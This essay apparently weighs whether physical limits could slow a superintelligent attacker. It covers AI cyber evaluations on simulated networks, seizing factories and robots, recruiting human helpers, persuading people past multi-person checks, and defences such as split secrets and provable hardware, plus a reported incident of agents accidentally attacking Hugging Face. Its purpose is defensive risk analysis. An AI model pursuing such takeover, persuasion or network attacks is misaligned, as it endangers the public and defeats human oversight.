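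AlphaFold is the best example of an approximation that made an exact calculation unnecessary. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Naam, writing before AlphaFold, cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of about two thirds of the test proteins roughly as accurately as laboratory measurements. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures and the sequences of related proteins, and it predicts shapes without simulating the forces between atoms as the protein folds. Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling.

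AlphaFold shows that prediction can be possible even when the physics is difficult, but it still depended on experiments. Its 170,000 training examples were protein structures that laboratories had measured since the late 1950s, and a thinker without that archive would have had much less to learn from. No comparable archive exists for machines that nobody has built, so their designer would have to collect the data first.

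How good the predictions need to be also depends on how many attempts the designer can make. If each design has a 1 percent chance of working, 300 different designs give a 95 percent chance that at least one works, so a designer with a large laboratory can manage with poor predictions. Someone who has to get a long plan right the first time needs better predictions, because a plan with five untested stages that each have an even chance of working succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

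### Shortening the wait

Thinking can't replace all of the waiting, but there are ways to shorten what remains. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and researchers settled on the design of Moderna's vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. The design took less than 1 percent of the time between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorisation, so a superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved only two days.

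Testing more people in parallel can shorten a trial. In the final trial, researchers compared about 15,000 vaccinated volunteers with 15,000 unvaccinated ones and waited for enough of them to catch the disease. If 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated volunteers falls ill each week and the researchers need 150 cases, they wait ten weeks with 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers and one week with 150,000.

But the researchers counted only cases that appeared at least two weeks after the second dose, and the doses were four weeks apart. The trial therefore had to take at least six weeks, however many people joined. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would have left less than three weeks for everything else.

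A trial also needs fewer people when the effect is stronger. The number needed varies with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect ten times as large takes about a hundredth as many people. Amodei observes that many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug prolongs life by a few months, which only a large study can measure reliably.

A few well-designed experiments can replace many poor ones. If one of 1,000 bottles contains a contaminant, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A clever tester can instead number the bottles in binary, mix a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1 into one sample, do the same for each of the other nine digits, and test the ten samples at once. The results give the contaminated bottle's number in binary. No scheme could use fewer than ten yes-or-no tests because, as Yudkowsky describes,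 each answer can rule out only half of the possibilities.

This works because the tester knows all ten tests beforehand. In most research, each result determines what to try next. A researcher with plenty of equipment could run the follow-up experiments for every possible result at once, but if each experiment has ten possible outcomes, each added round makes the work about ten times larger. Doing five rounds at once takes 11,111 experiments instead of five. Running the rounds at once is impossible when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a culture of modified cells.

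Robots can shorten the gaps between rounds of experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried about 350 recipes for inorganic powders in 17 days, with software choosing new recipes when old ones failed. Each sample still needed hours in a furnace, so the laboratory saved time by running several furnaces day and night. Outside chemists later disputed how many of its products were new.

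Biologists can also switch to organisms that reproduce faster.

| Organism | Time for one generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Yeast | 90 minutes | 15 hours |
| Fruit flies | 10 days | 3 months |
| Mice | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| People | 25 years | 250 years |

The faster organisms are less like people, so their results may not carry over. About nine in ten drugs that reach human trials fail, although most had looked promising in animals. Amodei hopes AI will produce better cell and animal models, and perhaps simulations, which would move more of the work to faster systems.

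Waits are hardest to shorten when the researcher is studying how something changes over time. Nobody can observe a drug's 20-year effects on people in less than 20 years. A researcher can only look for an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts the later effect. Checking that the sign is reliable also takes 20 years, unless somebody has already stored blood samples from people whose later health is known.

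An attacker working in secret has fewer of these options than an open research programme. It can't recruit 30,000 volunteers or run hundreds of furnaces without suppliers and neighbours noticing. But it needs only something that works, not proof of safety, and it can read the results of other people's experiments. It may still need to build and test a copy of its target. In 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's.

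## Which attacks come nowhere near a physical limit?

Stuxnet's makers needed real centrifuges because their target was a physical process, but many attacks involve no such process. Stealing a password, copying a database or moving money out of someone's account only requires copying or changing information that computers already hold. In Amdahl's terms, thinking makes up nearly the whole plan, so a faster mind speeds up nearly all of it.

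### Attacks made of information

In January 2003 a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 140 times as fast as *E. coli* bacteria can divide. Within ten minutes it had infected about 90 percent of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers. Its spread slowed earlier than it otherwise would have because its copies had filled the available bandwidth, which is an engineering limit.

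Money is also information. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A theft like that doesn't require moving anything physical, and an attacker can use the money to pay for physical steps later.

An attacker still has to wait for some things. If an attack needs 10,000 exchanges, one after another, with a computer on the other side of the Earth, they take 33 minutes at 200 milliseconds each. From a rented server 100 kilometres from the target, they take ten seconds. The attacker may also have to wait for a person to open an email or log in on Monday morning, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait. But the delay comes from human behaviour rather than a physical limit, and an attacker can reduce it by approaching many people at once.

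### How fast AI systems attack networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures AI attacks on simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

No model had finished it before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. AISI reported these runs in tokens, capped at 100 million per attempt, not hours. It did publish times for its hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately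 planted route for an attacker. The results for OpenAI's Astra models on that network came out in December.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
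| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | 42.6 hours |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

The row for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI (2026) reports that the two most reliable models had by then finished The Last Ones in 7 and 6 of 10 attempts.

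AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber attacks, so the public versions would not behave this way, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

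These times are for networks that nobody was watching. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other features that made the test easier, including a wrongly configured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks on their own. Epoch AI describes an attack outside tests in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

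None of the published times is close to a physical limit. If a model worked 100 times faster, the 15.4 hours would shrink to about nine minutes, plus the time the target's computers need to respond. The best models' capabilities also don't stay exclusive to a few companies for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers can't monitor or recall downloaded copies.

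### How fast AI systems write software

An attacker may also need new software, and trial and error takes little time in software development. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's models to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that translating the original 535,496 lines took 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, or about 33 times as long. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found convincing signs that it already ran on the new version.

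The project was well suited to AI. Bun already had tests with a million separate checks, so the models could immediately check each piece of the translation. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. Someone writing entirely new software has no finished original to compare it with. Still, a failed software test takes seconds or minutes, while a failed experiment on living cells takes days, and a programmer can run thousands of tests in parallel on rented computers.

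### The energy used by a thousand agents

The price of AI agents limits how much electricity they can use, because a company that covers its costs can't spend more on electricity than it charges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, or about $10.90 an hour. At that price, a thousand agents working for a day would cost $262,000. If all of that paid for electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the agents would use 1.9 × 10¹³ joules. The headline of Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a price under $6 an hour, which would cut the limit by almost half.

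The true figure must be far lower, because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff. One estimate assumes that each agent uses one Rubin accelerator, which draws two kilowatts. This is a guess, because a large model needs several accelerators but serves many users at once. The price of a cheaper model provides a check on this estimate. AISI puts the price of 100 million tokens from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, and an agent using tokens as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did would use 114 million a day.

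| Assumption | Energy for 1,000 agents for a day | How long the world's energy supply takes to match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's whole price pays for electricity | 1.9 × 10¹³ joules | 1 second |
| Each agent uses one Rubin accelerator | 1.7 × 10¹¹ joules | 9 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro's whole price pays for electricity | 1.0 × 10¹¹ joules | 5 milliseconds |

Even the highest estimate is about a two-hundredth of the energy of a one-megaton bomb. The middle estimate is a steady two megawatts, roughly the power that 1,600 American homes use.

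Training a model takes much more energy. The 10²⁹ FLOP that Forethought expected for GPT-6 would take about 10¹⁶ joules at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or nine minutes of the world's energy supply. Real training uses several times more. An attacker who steals or downloads a finished model doesn't have to use any of this energy.

### Taking over machines that already exist

An attacker who needs to move matter can take control of other people's machines instead of building any. The command takes almost no energy, and the machine's owner supplies the rest. If each of the world's roughly 1.5 billion cars and lorries holds 25 litres of fuel, their tanks together contain almost a day of the world's energy supply.

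The limit on this method is the number of machines that accept remote commands and what each can do. In 2015 two researchers showed they could interfere with a Jeep's brakes and transmission over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Most cars on the road are older or less connected, and many connected ones let a remote user do little more than unlock the doors or start the engine.

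About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts about two million of them in China. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that about 59 percent of new robots move parts or load other machines and 16 percent weld or solder. Nearly all stand in one place and do a job that engineers set up for them. Somebody who took over a car factory's robots could ruin the cars or the robots, but would need new tools and different parts to make anything else.

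Robots that could walk out of the factory are still rare. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian article on the IFR's data, reports that companies bought about 7,000 human-shaped robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, some of them only to collect training data for AI. Carmakers that test such robots usually have fewer than ten each. The several hundred million people who work in manufacturing outnumber industrial robots by roughly a hundred to one.

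### Could an attacker keep what it took?

An attacker who seizes machines eventually faces the limits on energy, material and transport, because machines wear out and need fuel. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that an industrial robot works for 12 years. A gas-fired power station stops soon after its pipeline stops delivering gas, and a nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months before it needs new fuel. Buyers of large transformers, which power grids need, commonly wait two years or more for delivery. Adding to the seized machines is harder than maintaining them, since every new factory needs machines from other factories.

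On one view, this makes a purely digital takeover fragile. An attacker that controls only computers depends on people to deliver fuel, replace parts and repair lines, and those people can stop work or take back manual control. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening circuit breakers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Vermeer's requirement that an AI be able to run without human maintenance rests on the same reasoning.

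The opposing view is that control of existing industry is enough, because the people who run it would have no reason to stop working if they didn't know whom they were working for. Employees rarely leave when their company changes hands, and most never meet whoever gives the orders. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies and have them rent servers and buy property, so that the attacker's base would legally belong to people.

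The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine gives some support to each side. Russian troops captured it in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff went on operating it under occupation. But many employees left, fighting repeatedly cut its power lines, and since September 2022 it has supplied no electricity to the grid. The soldiers could keep skilled people working there, but unlike a digital attacker, they were physically present.

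How fragile the takeover is also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker that only wants to survive needs little. On the middle estimate, a thousand agents could run on about 20 hectares of solar panels in a sunny place, with batteries for the night. If 5 percent of the accelerators failed each year, a thousand spares would last 20 years, provided somebody or something could install them. An attacker that only wants to do damage doesn't have to maintain anything. According to Engadget, an AI-powered hack put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days.

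Ruling a country or the world without willing human workers would take far more machines than exist. Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, matching 450 million factory workers would take 150 years. If production doubled every year, it would take about seven years, or somewhat less if each robot worked round the clock. An attacker might be willing to wait, but throughout that time it would need the cooperation of people who could discover what they were helping to build.

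## Which physical limits can a defender rely on?

An attacker that has seized machines still needs fuel, spare parts and people, but defenders can withhold these only if they notice what is happening. Physical limits work in a similar way. They help a defender only if they affect the attack that actually takes place and somebody can make use of the delay. Four questions test this:

- Can the attacker reach the same goal by a route that the limit doesn't affect?
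- Does the limit have a loophole, as the Landauer limit does for reversible computing?
- Does the limit put the attack out of reach, or at least delay it for longer than defenders need to notice and respond?
- Can defenders see the step that the limit slows down?

The last two questions are connected. Suppose the slow step takes a time T, and defenders need a time D to notice that it has begun and a time R to stop it. They succeed if

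T > D + R

If nobody can see the step, D is at least as long as T, and the defenders lose no matter how slow the attacker is. If the limit makes the attack infeasible, T is effectively infinite and nobody has to watch for the attack.

### Seven limits compared

| Limit | Headroom | Another route to the goal | Loophole | Long enough? | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching all 256-bit keys | A few hundred thousand, in energy per key | Getting the key or the message some other way | Reversible computing, at enormous cost; unknown mathematical shortcuts | Yes, by dozens of orders of magnitude | Doesn't matter |
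| Signal delay | About 2 | Deciding in advance, or running a copy near the target | None known | At most 0.2 seconds on Earth | No |
| Energy for computing | 100,000 to 1 million | Better software, or a model that somebody else trained | Reversible computing | No | Only large data centres |
| Energy for direct destruction | About 9,000, up to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | Stored energy, organisms that multiply, gases that trap heat | None known | Yes | Yes |
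| Fast growth | About 2, in the copying time of bacteria | Doing harm while still small | Machines that waste less energy | Only at very large scale | Yes, if somebody monitors heat |
| Construction | 240 to 600, in the doubling time of industry | Using machines that already exist | Better engineering | Often, at today's speeds | Often |
| Experiments | Unknown; Amodei guesses 10 for biology | Other people's results | Better predictions | Sometimes | Rarely |

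The headroom for key search is the gap in energy use between the best Bitcoin miners, which use 10 to 15 joules per trillion attempts, and an imaginary chip that works at the Landauer limit and erases 10,000 bits per key. Even the imaginary chip would need about 5 × 10³⁹ years of the world's energy supply to search all 256-bit keys.

The table shows that headroom alone is a poor guide to how well a limit protects defenders. Signal delay does little for them, although it has one of the smallest headrooms. Key search would still be hopeless for an attacker, even with one of the largest.

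Even the strongest limit rules out only one method of attack. A defender who uses 256-bit keys need not worry about an attacker trying every possible key, but still has to protect the key, the computers that use it and the people who know it. Likewise, the energy needed for direct destruction does not stop an attacker who releases energy that others have stored.

Construction time is the limit least firmly grounded in physics, but it may be the most useful in practice. New factories take months or years to build, and outsiders can see the orders, land and workers involved. But a defender who relies on slow construction is assuming that the attacker's engineers aren't much better than today's. Delays from experiments are harder to use, because a small laboratory is easy to hide and nobody outside knows how much the attacker has already learned.

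### How secure are the laws?

Experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942.

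Rutherford was right about the experiments of his time, but he mistook an engineering limit for a physical one. When a particle hit a nucleus and broke it, the pieces could carry away more energy than the particle had brought. But nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He didn't know of any process in which each broken nucleus would release the particles that break the next, but no law of nature ruled one out. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the same mistake in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, when he wrote that a machine able to carry one man through the air at will would need some new metal or new force.

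The laws behind the table have a different record, because people have looked hard for exceptions and the laws have survived.

Conservation of energy came under serious doubt around 1930. In one kind of radioactive decay, the emitted electrons had less energy than physicists expected, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

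The second law of thermodynamics is probabilistic, so it has exceptions, but only tiny ones. In 2002 researchers in Australia dragged a microscopic bead through water with a laser and saw it sometimes gain energy from the water's random motion, for up to a couple of seconds. The chance of extracting work W from heat at a single temperature T is at most e^(−W/kT). For a microjoule at room temperature, enough to lift a grain of rice about four millimetres, the limit is one chance in 10 to the power of 100 trillion.

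Particle accelerators test the light-speed limit every day. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider have about 7,000 times the energy of protons at rest, and they still travel about three metres per second slower than light. In 2011 a team in Italy reported that neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres and arrived 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, but the result was an error caused mainly by a badly connected cable.

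Carroll (2021), a physicist, gives a more general reason for confidence in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Modern theories of particles specify the range of energies in which they should hold. A theory that experiments have confirmed within its range should stay accurate there, whatever physicists discover outside it. Carroll argues that the tested range covers everything relevant to biology, chemistry and technology. According to *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019), nobody has found a deviation from the standard theory of particles at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, but physicists are practically certain that it fails at some higher energy. By comparison, a chemical bond involves a few electronvolts, and the reactions that power the Sun release about 27 million electronvolts for each helium nucleus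 they make.

Lance Fortnow objects in *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that leading minds could have made the same claim at many times in history, including after Newton. The warning is fair, but Newton's laws are still accurate for everything people used them for in 1800. Later physics mattered because it opened up new processes, such as nuclear fission, in conditions nobody had yet explored. An attacker might find another such process, but it would have to lie outside the range Carroll describes or be a combination of known effects that nobody has thought of, as the chain reaction was in 1933. Conservation of energy and the speed of light would very probably still apply to it.

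Signal delay, the energy for direct destruction and, apart from its known exception, the Landauer limit rest on laws of this quality. The energy needed for counting physically limits key search, but the assumption that an attacker has to count is a mathematical conjecture. Growth is limited by the physical need to get rid of heat, though the amount of heat per kilogram could be reduced. Construction times are nearly all engineering limits. Experiments face both physical and engineering limits, because better prediction could make many trials unnecessary, but not all of them. Rutherford's mistake is therefore most likely with growth, construction and experiments, where defenders tend to treat the best present method as the best possible one.

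### What if the argument is wrong?

A calculation that an attack is impossible may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument against it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it does. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be one in a million because of the possible flaw.

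Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also suggest that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable estimate, based partly on how often hospitals get drug doses wrong.

An argument has a theory, a model and calculations, and each can fail separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of its model. In 1897 he used sound physics of how heat flows through a solid to put the age at 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, and his model did not account for the Earth's interior moving and producing its own heat.

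The same division shows a defender where the argument is most likely to fail. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the relevant law is wrong, one in a thousand that the arithmetic is wrong, and one in 20 that the attack can avoid the limit. With these illustrative numbers, the argument has about a 5.1 percent chance of failing, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the attack avoids the limit. Arithmetic mistakes matter even less when the margin is huge. Schneier used the wrong temperature for the universe in his key-search calculation, but the conclusion stayed the same.

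A second, independent safeguard reduces the risk. If each of two safeguards has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25 percent. The risk does not fall this way if both safeguards depend on the same assumption.

### RAND's proposal

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, use this kind of layering against a superintelligence. They hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible because even a superintelligence can't escape limits that come from how much computing some problems need, how much anyone can learn from the available information, and how hard it is to manipulate the physical world. They don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

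RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow a framework from computer security. Engineers build protocols from primitives, which are basic building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics. Practices keep the protocols usable in real organisations, and a threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat a superintelligence as one more threat model, extraordinarily capable but still bounded.

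In the researchers' example, Alice and Bob exchange messages that an AI called AIvan tries to read. AIvan's abilities grow in stages, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and at each stage Alice and Bob add a layer of protection. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals get in or out, and switch to encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad made from truly random numbers. With each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing or energy and is more likely to be noticed.

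AIvan could still try to persuade a person to help him. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, and that defenders can require several people to act together. One way to do this is to split a secret between them. Suppose a door code is 7351. Alice gets a random number, 2684, and Bob gets the difference, 4667. Adding the two gives the code, but neither number alone reveals anything about it, however clever the thief is.

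Calculations about persuasion are less certain than calculations about the code. If three people must all agree and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of persuading each, it has only a 0.1 percent chance of persuading all three, assuming their reactions are independent. If any argument that convinces one would convince all, the chance is 10 percent. A defender can rely more on the risk of exposure. If one approach in five leads to a report, an attacker has only an 11 percent chance of making ten approaches without being reported.

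The Existential Risk Observatory, which had also objected to RAND's study of extinction, sees a great advantage in safeguards at the target. They would work against any AI, whoever built it and whatever its goals, including models that anyone can download. But the Observatory doubts that the plan would work, for several reasons.

The Observatory thinks some of the safeguards RAND recommends are too weak, since human attackers have already defeated them. It also questions who would do the work, because protecting so many systems better would need the support of leading politicians and probably the public, and it believes RAND's own experts still doubt that anything needs doing. RAND wants security engineers to evaluate their protections repeatedly and thoroughly, but that might take years, and AI might improve much faster. The Observatory says defenders would have to cover nuclear, chemical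 and biological weapons, food, water, power stations and a growing number of self-driving cars. Good encryption would also be no help against a weapon based on new science.

The objection about coverage is the most serious, because a limit blocks a route and an attacker needs only one that is still open. The objection about speed is easier to answer, because defenders can start before a superintelligence exists, and a shielded room or a split key doesn't weaken as the attacker becomes more intelligent. The Observatory itself accepts that nobody can yet show that the approach is unworkable, and it finds the part about persuasion stronger than the rest.

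### Can a proof act like a law of nature?

RAND starts from existing limits, while Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose creating new ones in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. If engineers could prove that a machine never performs a certain action, the proof would restrict a superintelligence as firmly as the speed of light does.

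Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has two main parts. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and run nothing without one, so that chips, drones or DNA synthesisers could not break their rules. They compare this with physics, saying that such hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine.

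The plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one may require searching through an enormous number of possibilities, while a program of about 300 lines can check any proof in standard mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the code and the proof, and people would only have to trust the checker. Engineers have proved properties of real software, including a small operating system called seL4, though with great effort. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a program worked out what a neural network had learned about adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved the code correct for all numbers.

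The two researchers also call this the only path to controllable advanced AI. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it.

That argument applies to a mathematical description of the computer, and critics dispute that its conclusion carries over to the machine itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, and a faulty transistor could still have made the software fail. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk.

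According to the critique, biology is far harder. To prove that a DNA sequence could never harm anyone, a computer would have to predict what it does in a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker similarly argues that formal verification only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world.

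In reply to the first critique, a reader pointed out that the proposals are to prove narrower claims, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, or that a synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens. Such proofs look much more achievable because engineers design the device to be easy to verify. They also guarantee less, because a synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list could still make a dangerous one that isn't on it.

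*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems the least of the difficulties, because the laws have held up so well. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a machine-checked proof makes the calculation almost certainly correct but leaves the model as doubtful as before. Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept this. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to put error limits on models of hardware and how to prove that a device would detect every physically possible kind of tampering. They also concede that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device.

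### The same limits slow defenders

Defenders have to move matter too, often more of it than attackers do. For COVID-19 vaccines, making and injecting the doses takes longer than transporting them. Eight billion doses of half a millilitre weigh 4,000 tonnes, and even with packaging that weighs 20 times as much, the world's air freight could carry them in about ten hours. If one person gives 100 injections a day, reaching everyone within a month takes 2.7 million people, and each patient then needs about two weeks to build up protection. The world actually took about a year to give its first nine billion doses.

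Repairs can be slower still. A new transformer can take years to arrive, and the largest weigh several hundred tonnes, so they travel by ship and on special railway wagons. A spare that is already in the country removes most of that delay. In 2012 an American government project moved lighter transformers, designed for emergencies, from St Louis to Houston and installed them in less than a week.

Stockpiles shorten the response time because the defender completes some of the physical steps before the attack. An attacker can also prepare in advance, but it has to do so in secret, whereas a defender can use ordinary factories and ask for help. However, defenders don't know which attack to prepare for, so they may have to store many things and use only one of them.

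Defenders are often delayed by something other than physics. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw the worm used, but tens of thousands of computers still lacked it when the worm spread. The outlook for responding to an AI that escapes human control is no better. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to such incidents, and that experts disagree on which AI capabilities could lead to one. D and R could therefore each be very long.

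Limits on computation also apply to both sides. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof from ongoing work that when a system checks the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, so a defender can't count on a fast method that always works. As with the attacker's problems, this result concerns the hardest cases, and practical checks may still catch most faults.

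### Two races

Suppose an attacker needs a million human-shaped robots and must have them built. Today's supply of precision gears is enough for only 500,000 a year, so the attacker needs new factories. If the factories take eight months to build, as Tesla's plant in Shanghai did, and another 12 months to produce the robots, T is 20 months. Gear makers would see orders larger than their whole industry could fill. If defenders need three months to become suspicious and nine more to find the buyer and stop the work, D + R is 12 months, and they stop the attacker eight months before the robots are finished.

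The result depends on engineering, because an attacker that built and produced twice as fast would finish in ten months, two months before the defenders could stop it. Binder's estimates of how fast industry could grow don't rule that out. The defenders could regain the lead by agreeing with gear makers beforehand that unusually large orders trigger an inspection, which might shorten D to a few weeks.

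In an epidemic the defenders start much further behind. Suppose ten people carry a new disease and the number of infections doubles every three days, as it did in many places early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If nobody changes their behaviour, there are 1,000 infections after 20 days and a billion after 80. Doctors notice the disease on day 20, a superintelligence designs a vaccine the same day, and regulators approve it in Amodei's two months. The first large deliveries take another month, so they arrive on day 110, a month after infections reach a billion.

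Slowing the disease would help, but a faster design wouldn't, since design already takes no time in this example. If people reduced their contacts from day 20 and the doubling time rose to 12 days, there would be about 180,000 infections on day 110. Keeping people apart doesn't require a factory and can begin as soon as somebody raises the alarm. If doctors had noticed the disease on day 10, at 100 infections, and everything else had also happened ten days earlier, there would be about 18,000 infections when the vaccine arrived.
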